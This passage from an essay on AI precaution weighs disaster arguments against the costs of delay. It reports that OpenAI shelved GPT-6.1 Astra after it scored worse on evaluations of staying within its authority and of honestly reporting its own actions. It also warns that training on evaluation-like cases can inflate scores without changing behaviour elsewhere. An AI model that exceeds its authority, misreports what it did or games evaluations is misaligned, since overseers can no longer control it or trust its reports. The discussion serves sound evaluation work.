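A second objection is that this principle would forbid almost anything, since someone can always imagine a disaster. Ord and colleagues answer that dropping a pencil has no plausible way of destroying the world, and that not dropping it seems just as likely to do so. For AI, experts have described plausible routes to disaster, and many give probabilities that are far from tiny. This is a good reason to take the warnings seriously, but not enough to work out how long a delay is worthwhile, because delaying useful AI also does harm, for example to patients who would have benefited from new treatments.

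Most decisions about AI involve a particular model, and developers can measure how that model behaves. For example, Ray (2026) reports in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* that OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra shortly before its planned October release because it "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety. According to Kanchwala (2026), in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*, the model did worse than its predecessor on two evaluations, one testing whether it stayed within its authority and the other how it reported its own actions.

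OpenAI could make its decision without settling whether alignment is possible in principle, because it had evidence that this model behaved worse than one people were already using. It released a later version, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. But such decisions depend on the quality of the tests behind them. If a company trained a model on cases much like those in the two evaluations, the model's scores would probably improve, but the results for Claude Sonnet 4.5 suggest that its behaviour elsewhere might not. To check whether it had, the company would need tests it had not used in training.
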